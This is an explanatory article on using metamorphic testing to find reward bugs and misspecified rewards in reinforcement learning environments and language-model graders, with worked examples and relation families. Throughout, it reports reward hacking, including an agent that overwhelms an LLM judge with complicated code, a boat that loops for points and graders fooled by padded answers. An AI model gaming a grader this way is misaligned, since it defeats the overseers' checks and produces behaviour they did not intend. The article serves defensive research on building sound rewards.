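# Finding reward specification flaws in training environments with metamorphic testing

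## What are metamorphic testing and reward flaws?

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody can say what the correct output is. The tester runs a program on one input, changes that input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks that the output changed, or stayed the same, as it should. A reward flaw is a mistake in the part of a reinforcement learning system that scores behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a model to score well, so the model can learn to exploit the mistake.

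Metamorphic testing suits this problem because often nobody can say in advance what score a long or untidy piece of behaviour should get. As of December 2026, though, no published study appears to have run a purpose-built metamorphic test suite on reward functions before training and then measured the results of training. Most of the evidence comes from closely related methods, such as testing trained agents and giving graders altered answers.

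### How a reward trains a model

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for testing trained agents, uses the example of a spaceship learning to land. At each step, the ship's controller receives information about the state of the world, including the ship's position, angle and turning speed, and whether its legs touch the ground. The controller then takes an action, which is to fire the main engine, fire the left or right thruster, or do nothing. A simulator works out the next state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and it is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt, from start to touchdown or crash. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely.

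In a Markov decision process, the usual formalism for reinforcement learning, the reward is a function R(s, a, s′) of the current state, the action and the next state. The formalism doesn't represent what the designer wanted, so the training process can learn the task only from the environment, meaning the simulator and the code that computes R.

Language models often train on a simpler version of this loop, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a prompt p and writes an answer y, and a program checks the answer and returns a reward r(p, y) of 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives hidden unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical checks. The program replaces human raters or a model that imitates them. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath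 and Tülu 3. RLVR only works where a program can check the output, and even there the reward usually captures "only a narrow notion of quality", according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

In an agent task, the model takes a series of actions before it is graded. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training environments. In a typical coding task they describe, the model gets a software repository with failing tests and tools to edit it, and a grader runs the tests once the model has finished. In another task, the model has to build a pivot table in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution, which the task's author takes to be correct. Common training algorithms sample several attempts at the same task and shift the model towards those that scored higher. If a bad attempt passes the grader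 while honest ones fail, training therefore shifts the model towards the bad one. Getting a high reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, and the interviewees consistently ranked robustness against it as the most important quality of a good environment.

### Reward bugs and reward misspecification

A reward bug is a coding error that makes the computed reward differ from the one its author intended. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one that occurred when OpenAI researchers were training a language model to continue text in a style that human raters liked. The reward combined a score that predicted the raters' judgment with a penalty for drifting too far from natural language. A code cleanup flipped the sign of the score, which on its own would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also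 flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent while training pushed the model toward whatever raters liked least. Because the raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening text was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

Most reward bugs are mundane. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) collects several from widely used libraries. In RLlib, an agent with no last observation got a reward of 0 instead of the one from the environment. Version 0.4.2 of Tianshou dropped the rewards that a player earned while its opponent was moving, and neither fault raised an error.

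Reward misspecification is a different failure, in which the code correctly computes the reward its designer specified, but that reward does not express what the designer wanted. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, human players try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough and trained an agent on it. The agent ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

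DeepMind (2020) analyses the race as a case of reward shaping, in which the designer adds intermediate rewards because the reward for the final goal is too sparse to learn from. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the bonus for a move depends only on how much better the new state is than the old one, so a loop back to the starting point earns no bonus overall. The points in CoastRunners were not potential-based, and looping earned more than finishing the race.

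The distinction matters for testing because the two failures are found in different ways. Anyone who compared the rewards for two texts of plainly different quality would have seen that the code with the flipped sign was broken. In the boat game, every target gave the points the rules specified, so a tester would have had to state an expectation about racing that the score did not include. The distinction is somewhat less clear for language model graders. A test suite that omits a case runs exactly as written, but its author may never have thought about that case.

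### The oracle problem

An ordinary software test pairs an input with an expected output. An oracle is whatever decides whether the program passes the test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as distinguishing desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. This is easy for a program that sorts a list, but for a compiler or a large numerical simulation, working out the right output independently may take as much work as writing the program again.

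Rewards have the same problem. A designer can't look up how many points a landing should get if the ship comes down hard, slightly off target, with a third of its fuel left, and that is partly why they wrote a reward function. Graders for language models also have to handle a wide range of valid answers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, points out that question answering, code and agent planning often allow many acceptable outputs and that manual checking does not scale. Someone can label a few dozen answers by hand, but a model in training will produce millions.

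Metamorphic testing gives up on judging single outputs and judges pairs. Let f be the program under test. A metamorphic relation consists of a condition R_in on two inputs and a condition R_out on the two outputs:

if R_in(x₁, x₂) holds, then R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)) must hold.

The original input x₁ is the source case and the altered input x₂ is the follow-up case, though the general definition allows more than two inputs. A pair that satisfies R_in but breaks R_out is a violation. If the relation holds for the correct program, a violation means that f has a fault, but a program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong.

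The textbook example is the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(180° − x). R_in is x₂ = 180° − x₁, and R_out is equality. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) uses 57.3° as the source case, which makes 122.7° the follow-up case. A correct program returns 0.8415 for both, while the paper's faulty program returns 0.8415 and then 0.8402. The tester can tell that the program is faulty without looking up the correct sine, but can't tell from the violation alone which of the two numbers is wrong.

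Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the usual approach missed a fault. They tested another faulty sine program on five angles with well-known sines (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2), and it got all five right. They then used ten relations to build follow-up cases from the same angles. Every angle exposed the fault through at least two relations, and π/2 did so through seven. The relations differed widely in how well they detected the fault. The one above, sin(x) = sin(π − x), exposed it for two of the five angles, one that links the sines of three angles and their sum exposed it for all five, and sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) never exposed it.

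*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes metamorphic relations from assertions, which are checks that a programmer places inside the code, such as "the reward must never exceed 1". An assertion has to hold within every single run, whereas a metamorphic relation connects different runs. The relation does not have to be an equality. In the survey's search engine example, adding a keyword to a query should not increase the number of results. A search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the pair satisfied the relation.

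### Origins, and a success with compilers

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the name in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers examine failing tests closely but usually do nothing further with passing ones. They proposed deriving new tests from the passing ones, and chose the name because the new cases evolve from the old. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Checking that a path is the shortest is impractical in a large network. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B equals the shortest distance from B to A, so a tester can run the search in both directions and compare the results. A program that updates its distances wrongly will probably make different errors in each direction. Numerical programmers had already checked identities of this sort, and according to Segura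 and colleagues, the report's contribution was to extend the idea to any kind of relation.

Metamorphic testing had one of its clearest successes with compilers, the programs that translate source code into something a machine can run. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), Le, Afshari and Su ran existing C programs on chosen inputs, recorded which lines never executed, and deleted some of those lines at random. The shortened program must behave exactly like the original on those inputs, because the deleted lines never ran. They then compiled and ran both versions, and any difference in output revealed a compiler bug.

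Deleting idle code can affect a compiler's output because it changes how the compiler optimises the program. The compiler has to produce code that works for every input and cannot determine which lines will stay idle. In one case, Le and colleagues started from a small program in the GCC compiler's test suite, which every compiler they tried compiled correctly. After they deleted some lines that never ran, one function became short enough for the Clang compiler to copy it directly into the code that called it. Two optimisation steps then clashed and the result was wrong.

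In eleven months the method produced 147 confirmed, distinct bug reports for GCC and LLVM (the project to which Clang belongs), and developers had fixed more than 100 of them by the time the paper appeared. Most of the bugs were not crashes but miscompilations, where the compiler produces wrong code without warning. Le and colleagues called their approach differential testing, but a check that compares one compiler's results on two related inputs fits the definition of a metamorphic relation. The compilers were mature and heavily tested, which makes the count more impressive than it would be for a research prototype.

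### Policy, simulator or reward

In reinforcement learning the letter f can stand for three different things, and it is worth asking which one before reading any result.

Most published work tests the policy. Gross and colleagues suggest doubling the gravity in the landing task and checking that the trained agent uses more thrust. *MDPMORPH* alters the state in which an episode starts and compares the states, actions and rewards that follow. A violation points to a fault in the trained network, so these tests can't be run until a network has been trained. They can also miss a reward flaw entirely, because a boat that circles the lagoon consistently from any starting point would satisfy many reasonable relations about consistent behaviour.

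Testing the simulator doesn't require a policy. If a tester switches the engines off and drops the ship from rest in a vacuum, doubling the gravity should reduce the fall time by a factor of √2, whatever the height. This test makes the same change to the input as the policy test, but a violation means that the physics code is wrong.

When f is the reward function or the grader, the inputs are behaviours or answers, and the outputs are scores. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes a check of this type. The check takes action sequences that solve the task, changes them in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid, and submits both versions to the grader. When the benchmark's developers used an early version of the grader as a reward, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge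 and led it to accept wrong answers. Adding a style check fixed the problem.

### Why look before training

The simplest reason to look for flaws before training is that training takes far more compute than checking a grader. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU hours. A metamorphic check runs the grader only twice for each pair of inputs. Other kinds of audit show a similar gap, even at small scale. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict how models will exploit language-model judges. Its audits took about 12 hours on a modest GPU, while its main training experiment took about 175 hours on a much larger one. Barber and Denain put the usual price of a single task at $200 to $2,000 and cite an estimate of about $2,400 for the compute used to train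 on it, so a broken task can waste more money in training than it cost to buy.

Waiting for training to reveal the flaw is also unreliable. Gou and Lu deliberately corrupted the observations, actions, rewards and episode endings passed between environment and trainer in four simulated control tasks. When they corrupted up to 10 percent of the values, a threshold on the learning curve caught at most one faulty run in ten. When they set every reward to zero on Pendulum, where zero is the best possible total, the training log looked perfect while the policies actually scored between −1196 and −1639. Most of the undetected faults did little measurable harm to the final policy in these simple tasks, but the learning curve was still poor evidence that the reward was right. Once a flaw does show up in behaviour, correcting the code does not undo what the model has learned from it, which may include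 wider misbehaviour.

Audits done before training can miss many problems. The team that trained *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its environments before launch, then merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public coding environment, SWE-Gym, left the real fix for each bug readable in the repository's history. The team concluded that "the real test came during training", when increasingly capable agents worked to maximise the reward.

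## What would a metamorphic relation for a reward look like?

A reward function is a program, so a tester can run it on hand-written behaviour without a trained model. R(t, b) denotes the reward for behaviour b on task t. The task includes everything that stays fixed during an attempt, such as the starting state, the instructions and any hidden tests. The behaviour is whatever the reward function scores. For a robot, that is a list of states and actions. For a language model, it may be an answer or the files it leaves in a folder. If the function gives a reward at each step, R(t, b) is the total for the whole attempt.

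Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tested published rewards for self-driving cars this way in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They compared two hypothetical drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. The test only required them to judge that the crash should score lower than staying parked, without deciding what a crash should score. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards they studied closely, and seven of those nine gave the drive that crashed a higher total reward.

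The other two rewards failed a finer check, which measures how much risk a reward permits. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. This reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on six trips out of ten averages 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, which is more than it would earn by staying parked. Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even crash rate for all nine rewards, and even the lowest was about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world risk is irrelevant.) A heavy crash penalty might teach an agent early in training never to drive, but Knox and colleagues suggest handling that with a better starting policy, or with a penalty that grows to its proper size during training.

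### Four families

Most useful checks on a reward belong to one of four families, and the table gives illustrative examples. In the formulas, h is a harmless change, d is damage to a correct result, and t′ is an altered task for which b is no longer correct.

| Family | Relation | Landing a spaceship | Grading a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | R(t, h(b)) = R(t, b) | Mirror the whole flight from left to right | Write the correct answer 1/2 as 0.5 |
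| Degradation | R(t, d(b)) < R(t, b) | Replace a soft touchdown with a crash | Change one digit of the correct answer |
| Repetition | R(t, b plus a detour) ≤ R(t, b) | Hop off the pad and land again | Submit the same answer twice |
| Task change | R(t′, b) < R(t, b) | Move the pad but keep the old flight | Change a number in the question but keep the old answer |

With a pass/fail grader, the strict inequalities mean that the first run must pass and the second must fail.

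Invariance relations mostly catch graders so narrow that they reject good work. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, use one to screen a set of 1,170 environments for training agents on long tasks. They rewrite a correct output in ways that keep its meaning and admit the environment only if the grade stays the same.

A change meant to be harmless can easily alter the meaning. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of defect-detection tools which found that many publicly shared code edits, supposedly meaning-preserving, changed what the code did. Changes to written answers have a similar problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests maths graders on altered answers that include percentages and spelled-out numbers. But if a question asks for a fraction, a grader that rejects "50%" in place of 1/2 is working correctly.

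Degradation relations test for the opposite mistake, where bad work keeps its score. Hu and colleagues apply theirs to each component of the reward separately. They start from a workspace that passes, damage what a component is supposed to measure, and require that component's value to fall. Checking each component matters because the total can hide a fault. A ship that crashes early also saves fuel, and its total might fall by the right amount even if the landing component had stopped working and the crash penalty caused the whole drop.

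The damage can also be an addition. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where the right score can be computed exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role, and a language model explains the decision by citing the features that caused it. The exact score (an F1 score, less some penalties for length and wrong decisions) is highest when the model cites all the causes and nothing else. A common, simpler grader checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Suppose three features settle it and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is about 0.55, compared with 1 for an explanation that cites only the three. The simpler grader gives both explanations full marks.

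Arunkumar and colleagues used this kind of check to measure how often a grader preferred the worse of two texts, counting a tie as half. They wrote faithful, partial, padded and wrong explanations for 60 cases. The cheaper grader preferred the worse text in 20.8 percent of pairs, and a grader that looked only at the decision word did so in 50.4 percent, which is about chance. The researchers could rank any two texts because they could compute the exact score. Most testers can't, so they can rank only obvious pairs, such as a good answer and a damaged copy of it.

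### Repetition: the robot that turns back

Suppose a robot starts 10 steps from its goal and gets +1 for each step closer, 0 for each step away, and 20 on arrival. The direct route earns 10 + 20 = 30. If the robot first makes a detour of one step away and one step back, it earns 0 for the step away and +1 for each of the 11 steps toward the goal. Its total is then 11 + 20 = 31, so the repetition relation fails. Each further detour adds another point, so with no time limit the robot maximizes its reward by repeating the detour forever and never reaching the goal.

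This example is an illustration, but the fault is real. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. The boat in CoastRunners earned points in much the same way.

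The standard repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the hand-made bonus with

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives i steps into the attempt counts γⁱ times its face value. For the robot, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, a step closer from distance 10 earns −9 − (−10) = +1, and a step away earns −11 − (−10) = −1. The robot now has to pay back on the way out what it earns on the way in.

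The same holds for a route of any shape, because the bonuses telescope. Over N steps with γ = 1 they add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The potential is −10 at the robot's starting point and 0 at the goal, so the bonuses sum to 10 whichever route it takes. With discounting, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), which is also 10 here because the potential at the goal is zero.

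| Reward | Direct route | With one detour |
|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Original, γ = 0.99 | 27.83 | 28.27 |
| Potential-based, γ = 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Potential-based, γ = 0.99 | 28.27 | 27.91 |

Without discounting, the detour earns the same return as the direct route, which satisfies the relation, and a small penalty per step would make it earn less. With discounting, it earns less even without that penalty, because the 20 points arrive two steps later. Heavier discounting would also have hidden the original fault. At γ = 0.95, the direct route earns more even under the unrepaired reward (20.63 against 19.57). A tester should therefore try the relation at more than one discount factor.

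The tester also has to score whole runs. At γ = 0.99, the two moves of the detour earn 0.199 points under the repaired reward, which looks like a violation on its own. But the detour delays the rest of the route by two steps, and the extra discounting lowers the return from those later steps by more than 0.199 points.

Ng and colleagues proved that a potential-based bonus never changes which policy is best. They also showed that any other addition, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy score best unless the designer knows more about how the task works. The theorem holds even if the original reward is flawed, so if 20 points for arrival was a bad choice, the bonus won't correct it.

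The guarantee can fail at the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With the bonus included, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if only because time ran out, prevents this. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states the same condition for a controller of language-model agents.

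Grześ's result gives another relation to test: for two complete runs from the same starting state, the difference between their total rewards must be the same with and without the bonus. Suppose the robot runs out of time 4 steps from the goal. Without the bonus, it earns 0 and the direct route earns 20, a gap of 20. If the code doesn't set the potential to zero at the time-out, the stranded robot gets a bonus of 6 points and the direct route gets 10, so the gap grows to 24. With the potential set to zero, both runs get 10 and the gap is 20 again. The bonus then favours neither run, because every complete run from that start gets the same 10 points, even if it never reaches the goal.

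Designers often skip all this. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed rewarded ways of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, as well as results. Eight of those 13 were among the ten they studied closely, and none of the eight explained which part of the reward was the real objective and which was guidance. Language models that write rewards make the same kind of mistake. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the model-generated rewards in its experiments carried no such guarantee, and bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs. A one-off milestone bonus can't accumulate, but it can still change which route is best. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by asking the model for a measure of progress and using it as Φ.

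A poor potential may slow learning, but it does not make detours worthwhile, and some evidence suggests that the slowdown can be small. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) tested potentials built from physical models whose masses were wrong by up to 100 percent, and the agents learned about as well as with the correct masses.

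Graded language tasks have detours too. Imagine a coding environment that gives a point each time a failing test starts to pass, with no penalty when a passing test breaks. An agent could keep earning points by repeatedly breaking and fixing the same function, as the robot does with its task. Hu and colleagues prevent this by measuring how complete the workspace is on a scale from 0 to 1 and rewarding the change in that score after every turn, so an agent that undoes finished work loses as much reward as it gains by redoing it.

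They deliberately depart from Ng's recipe, however, by keeping a quarter of the final progress score as partial credit, because otherwise the model would learn nothing from a hard task on which every attempt fails. A run that passes earns 1.25 and a run that fails earns at most 0.25, so no failed run can beat a successful one. But a policy that never passes can still average more than one that sometimes does. A policy that passes one time in ten and otherwise makes no progress would average 0.125, while one that never passes but always gets 90 percent of the way would average 0.225. Comparing single runs wouldn't reveal this, just as ranking a crash below a parked car didn't reveal how many crashes a reward would allow.

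The simplest repetition test for a grader is to submit the same answer twice. Suppose a language-model judge wrongly accepts a bad answer one time in ten, independently each time, and the environment keeps the best verdict. Submitting that answer five times then succeeds 41 percent of the time. The relation applies only if the second submission is identical, since a corrected answer may well deserve a higher reward. Similarly, in control tasks the detour has to return to the same state in every respect that matters, since a delivery robot that comes back with another parcel, for example, has done something useful.

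### Changing the task

The first three families don't change the task, so they can all miss a grader whose score doesn't depend on it. A task-change relation changes the question but keeps the answer. For example, if a train covers 120 km in 2 hours, its average speed is 60 km/h. If the distance is changed to 180 km, the grader must reject 60. If the distance is changed to 240 km and the time to 4 hours, 60 is still correct, so the test becomes an invariance check and the grader must still accept it. The tester therefore has to know that the old answer is now wrong, either by working out the new one or by making a change that rules the old one out.

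A subtler mistake is to change the question but not the stored reference solution, which many graders compare answers with. The old answer will then pass, and the violation shows only that the question and the reference solution no longer match. The tester has to change whatever they both derive from.

Hu and colleagues make that possible by generating the prompt, the input files and the grader from one hidden description of the correct result. Changing a random seed then produces a new version of the task with a new right answer. Every environment must give a score of zero to several cheating attempts, including an output hard-coded for a single seed. They also submit stale outputs, which are plausible but wrong, and require the grader to fail them.

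Arunkumar and colleagues measured the effect of an outdated grader by removing one rule at a time from its copy of an access policy, leaving the real policy unchanged. Removing the most important rule changed the verdict in about 10 percent of the 124,416 possible situations, and removing the least important changed it in about 2 percent. A tester could expose the gap by taking a request that the missing rule doesn't affect and changing it so that the rule applies and reverses the decision. The outdated grader would still accept the old decision. This works only if the tester knows that the rule exists.

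Renaming every object in a task, which researchers call isomorphic perturbation testing, is a related way to find answers that depend on surface details.

### How to run the tests

The first four steps below are the four phases of metamorphic testing that Zheng and colleagues describe. The last two cover what to do when a relation fails.

1. Choose the source cases. Reference solutions are the natural place to start, because degradation and task-change relations need behaviour that is right to begin with. Hu and colleagues take the precaution of having two solvers, written independently, and they reject an environment if the two ever produce different outputs. It is worth adding some mediocre behaviour as well, since that is what a model produces early in training.

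2. Transform each case, making one small change at a time. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, gives this advice for testing trained policies, where a policy that copes with a hard situation will almost always cope with a much easier one, so a big change reveals nothing. Small changes help with rewards too. Almost any grader will notice that an answer is missing, but a minus sign in the wrong place is a better test.

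3. Run the reward on both cases, with the same random seed and the same version of the code. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can give different outputs for the same input even at settings meant to remove randomness, so a tester who uses one as a judge needs several runs of each case. In control tasks the tester can replay the actions through the simulator or write out the states directly. A replay lets simulator faults into the result, while hand-written states may describe a flight that no ship could make.

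4. Compare the two scores, and the separate components if there are any. Decimal scores need a small tolerance for rounding.

5. Shrink the failing pair. Suppose a robot's 60-step wander outscores the direct route. The tester deletes parts of the wander and scores it again, keeping each deletion that leaves the violation in place, until only one step away and one step back remain. That pair practically explains itself. Hypothesis, a Python testing library that Ray uses to generate cases, can do this kind of shrinking automatically.

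6. Classify the cause. It may be a reward bug or a misspecified reward, but the fault may also lie in the simulator, in the relation or in the test program.

Deciding whether a result is a bug can take judgement. Ray found that math-verify, a widely used checker for mathematical answers, accepted all ten test answers that contained the right number somewhere but not in the required final-answer format. Ray calls this a mismatch with a stricter rule rather than a clear bug, and a team that never told its model to use that format might want those answers to pass. The people involved have to agree on what the task requires before anyone changes the code.

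Testers also tend to suspect their own tools last. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which studies how to check software written by AI agents, the test runner couldn't run a certain type of test, but it reported every test of that type as a failure instead of reporting the problem. Nobody noticed until the agent that had written the software rejected the supposed counterexamples. The fault caused more errors than the tests themselves did.

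All of this can run quickly. Hu and colleagues generate an environment, run both reference solvers and prepare the hidden checks in a median of 30 seconds of processor time. Most of the effort goes into writing the generators and the relations.

### Where relations come from

The first place to look for relations is the task description, because nearly every requirement in it implies one. "Don't edit the tests" implies that a run that edits the tests must not get a higher reward than the same run without the edit. "Answer in metres" implies that a correct answer must lose its mark if the unit is changed to feet and the number stays the same.

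Other relations come from symmetries and physical laws. If nothing in a landing task distinguishes left from right, the mirrored flight must earn the same reward. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael recover physical constraints from recorded motion instead of writing them by hand. One simple example is that when a simulator reports an angle as a sine and a cosine, their squares must add up to 1. But such constraints test the simulator and don't show whether the reward favors the right behavior.

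People who know a task can often say which of two situations is easier, even when they can't measure how hard either one is. Enişer gives fewer obstacles, more fuel and later deadlines as examples of changes that make a task easier, and notes that a program could generate some of these changes automatically. Enişer uses the changes to test policies, but they can also be used to test rewards. A flight that misses ten rocks also misses any nine of them, so removing a rock must not lower the flight's score.

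Past exploits can also supply test pairs. When a trained agent does something strange, Knox and colleagues suggest editing its run as little as possible to remove the strange behavior, then scoring both versions. If the worse version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole, and the pair can stay in the test suite for every later version of the reward. In *Gaia2*, an agent learned to overwhelm the judge with complicated code. A correct action and the same action stuffed with code could have become one of these pairs.

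Language models can now write relations too, but the evidence on their quality is mixed. Zheng and colleagues describe an early study in which ChatGPT proposed relations for nine programs. Some were correct, including some for programs that nobody had tested this way before, but a large share were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a later study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also produced a mix of valid relations that human testers had missed and plausible ones that were false. More guidance seems to help. For a program used in the safety design of thermal-hydraulic systems, one method had the model check its own suggestions and revise them after expert feedback. It recovered all 44 relations that experts had identified and added 24 more.

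Those results come from ordinary software rather than rewards, and the models in the two broader studies are several generations old, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* reports more recently that between 0.7 and 2.3 percent of machine-written tests in general asserted something false, mostly by requiring behaviour that the specification left open. A person had approved the specification for those tests. Rewards often lack such a clear specification, and a model that has to infer what the designer wanted will probably do worse.

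A team can screen machine-written relations by running them on a reward it already trusts and on copies of that reward with deliberate faults, known as mutants. A relation that the trusted reward breaks is probably wrong, and one that every mutant satisfies isn't much use. A new reward has no trusted version, so someone has to read the relations and decide whether they are true. That is easier than reading the reward code because each relation is a single claim about two cases.

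It also helps if different people or models write the relations and the reward. If the same model writes both from the same misreading of the task, the reward will satisfy the relations even though both are wrong. Hu and colleagues guard against a similar problem by requiring that the reference solvers, the grader and the progress score share no code. Components that share no code can still reflect the same misunderstanding, which a person who knows the task's purpose is more likely to notice.

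## What does a failed or passed relation prove?

The designer intended a reward R*, and the code computes a reward R. A relation is supposed to be a necessary property of R*, in the wording of *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022), meaning that R* satisfies it on every pair of cases it covers. If R breaks such a relation on even one pair, then R differs from R* on at least one of the two cases, however many other pairs have passed.

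A pass proves only that R satisfied the relation on this pair of cases. R may be right on both, or wrong on both in a way that still satisfies the relation. For example, a reward that always returns 0 passes every invariance test.

Many passes support a statistical claim about how often a relation holds. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) describes an algorithm that generates follow-up cases until enough have passed to accept that the probability of passing is at least a chosen value. If 1,000 random pairs produce no violation, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such pairs would violate the relation. But this bound applies only to pairs drawn from the tester's random generator. A model in training makes far more attempts than the tester, and training favours whichever ones score well, so the model may well find an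 exploit that random testing would almost never hit.

### A driving reward that ignores collisions

Suppose a driving reward gives one point for every 100 metres of progress, subtracts one for each red light the car runs, and ignores collisions. A car that drives 5 km without running a red light earns 50 points, and it earns the same for the mirror image of that drive. Any number of mirrored drives would pass this test, because mirroring changes neither the distance nor the number of red lights run. The relation can expose a reward that treats left and right differently, but a reward that treats them the same will pass even if it is wrong in other ways.

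A degradation test does catch the omission. The tester adds a collision in the last metre of the drive and requires the score to fall. The score stays at 50, so the test fails. The collision has to come at the end because a crash halfway would cut the score to 25 through lost distance alone, and the test would pass despite the omission.

The tester has to think of collisions before testing for them, and other omissions are easier to overlook. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward for progress that leaves out passenger comfort, so harsh acceleration and braking don't lower the car's reward. They list eight things that a driving reward should probably cover, including fuel, wear on the vehicle and obeying the law. Someone who has not seen the reward code could write a similar list for any task, and the tester could then write at least one degradation test for each item.

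Even a complete list would check only that the reward changes in the right direction, not by the right amount. A penalty of 0.01 points for a collision passes the test, and so does a reward that counts the same damage twice, once as a collision and once as a repair bill. Knox and colleagues note that a failed comparison, meaning a wrong ordering, reveals a flaw but does not by itself show how severe it is.

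The omission is most likely to go unnoticed when the same person or model writes both the reward and the relations. Suppose a designer and an independent tester each forget collisions in one project out of ten. Both will forget them in only one project out of a hundred. If one person does both jobs, collisions could be missing from both the reward and the relations in as many as one project out of ten, and every test would pass in those projects.

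Deriving the relations from the reward code is even worse. *GenMorph* (2023), a tool that automatically generates relations for ordinary functions, identifies false alarms by what the program does, which may differ from what its author intended. Relations made that way for the driving reward would treat it as correct that collisions don't affect the reward. They could still show when a later edit changes the reward by accident. A language model that reads the reward code before proposing relations could make the same mistake, so it is safer to give it only the task description.

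### When the relation is wrong

A violation doesn't prove that the reward is flawed if the relation itself is false. For example, on a road where traffic keeps right, the mirror test turns a careful drive in the right-hand lane into a drive into oncoming traffic, and a correct reward gives the mirrored drive a lower score. The tester would have to mirror the traffic rule and the other cars too, or use the relation only where the side of the road doesn't matter.

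The shortest-path relation in the 1998 report by Chen and colleagues has a similar limit, since it doesn't apply when some links run only one way. The report also gave a relation that does work on such networks. The tester picks a junction on the route the program returned, then asks the program for the shortest distance from the start to the junction and from the junction to the destination. These two distances must add up to the original answer.

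A relation may hold only under certain conditions, which *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) calls its applicability condition. Testers can easily leave part of this condition out. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tested a correct calculator program on 100 random pairs of digits. Under one relation, multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 had to increase their sum. The relation held in 99 percent of cases and failed when both numbers were 0. A reward with a minimum score of 0 would produce the same kind of false alarm, because adding a collision to a drive that already scores 0 can't lower its score.

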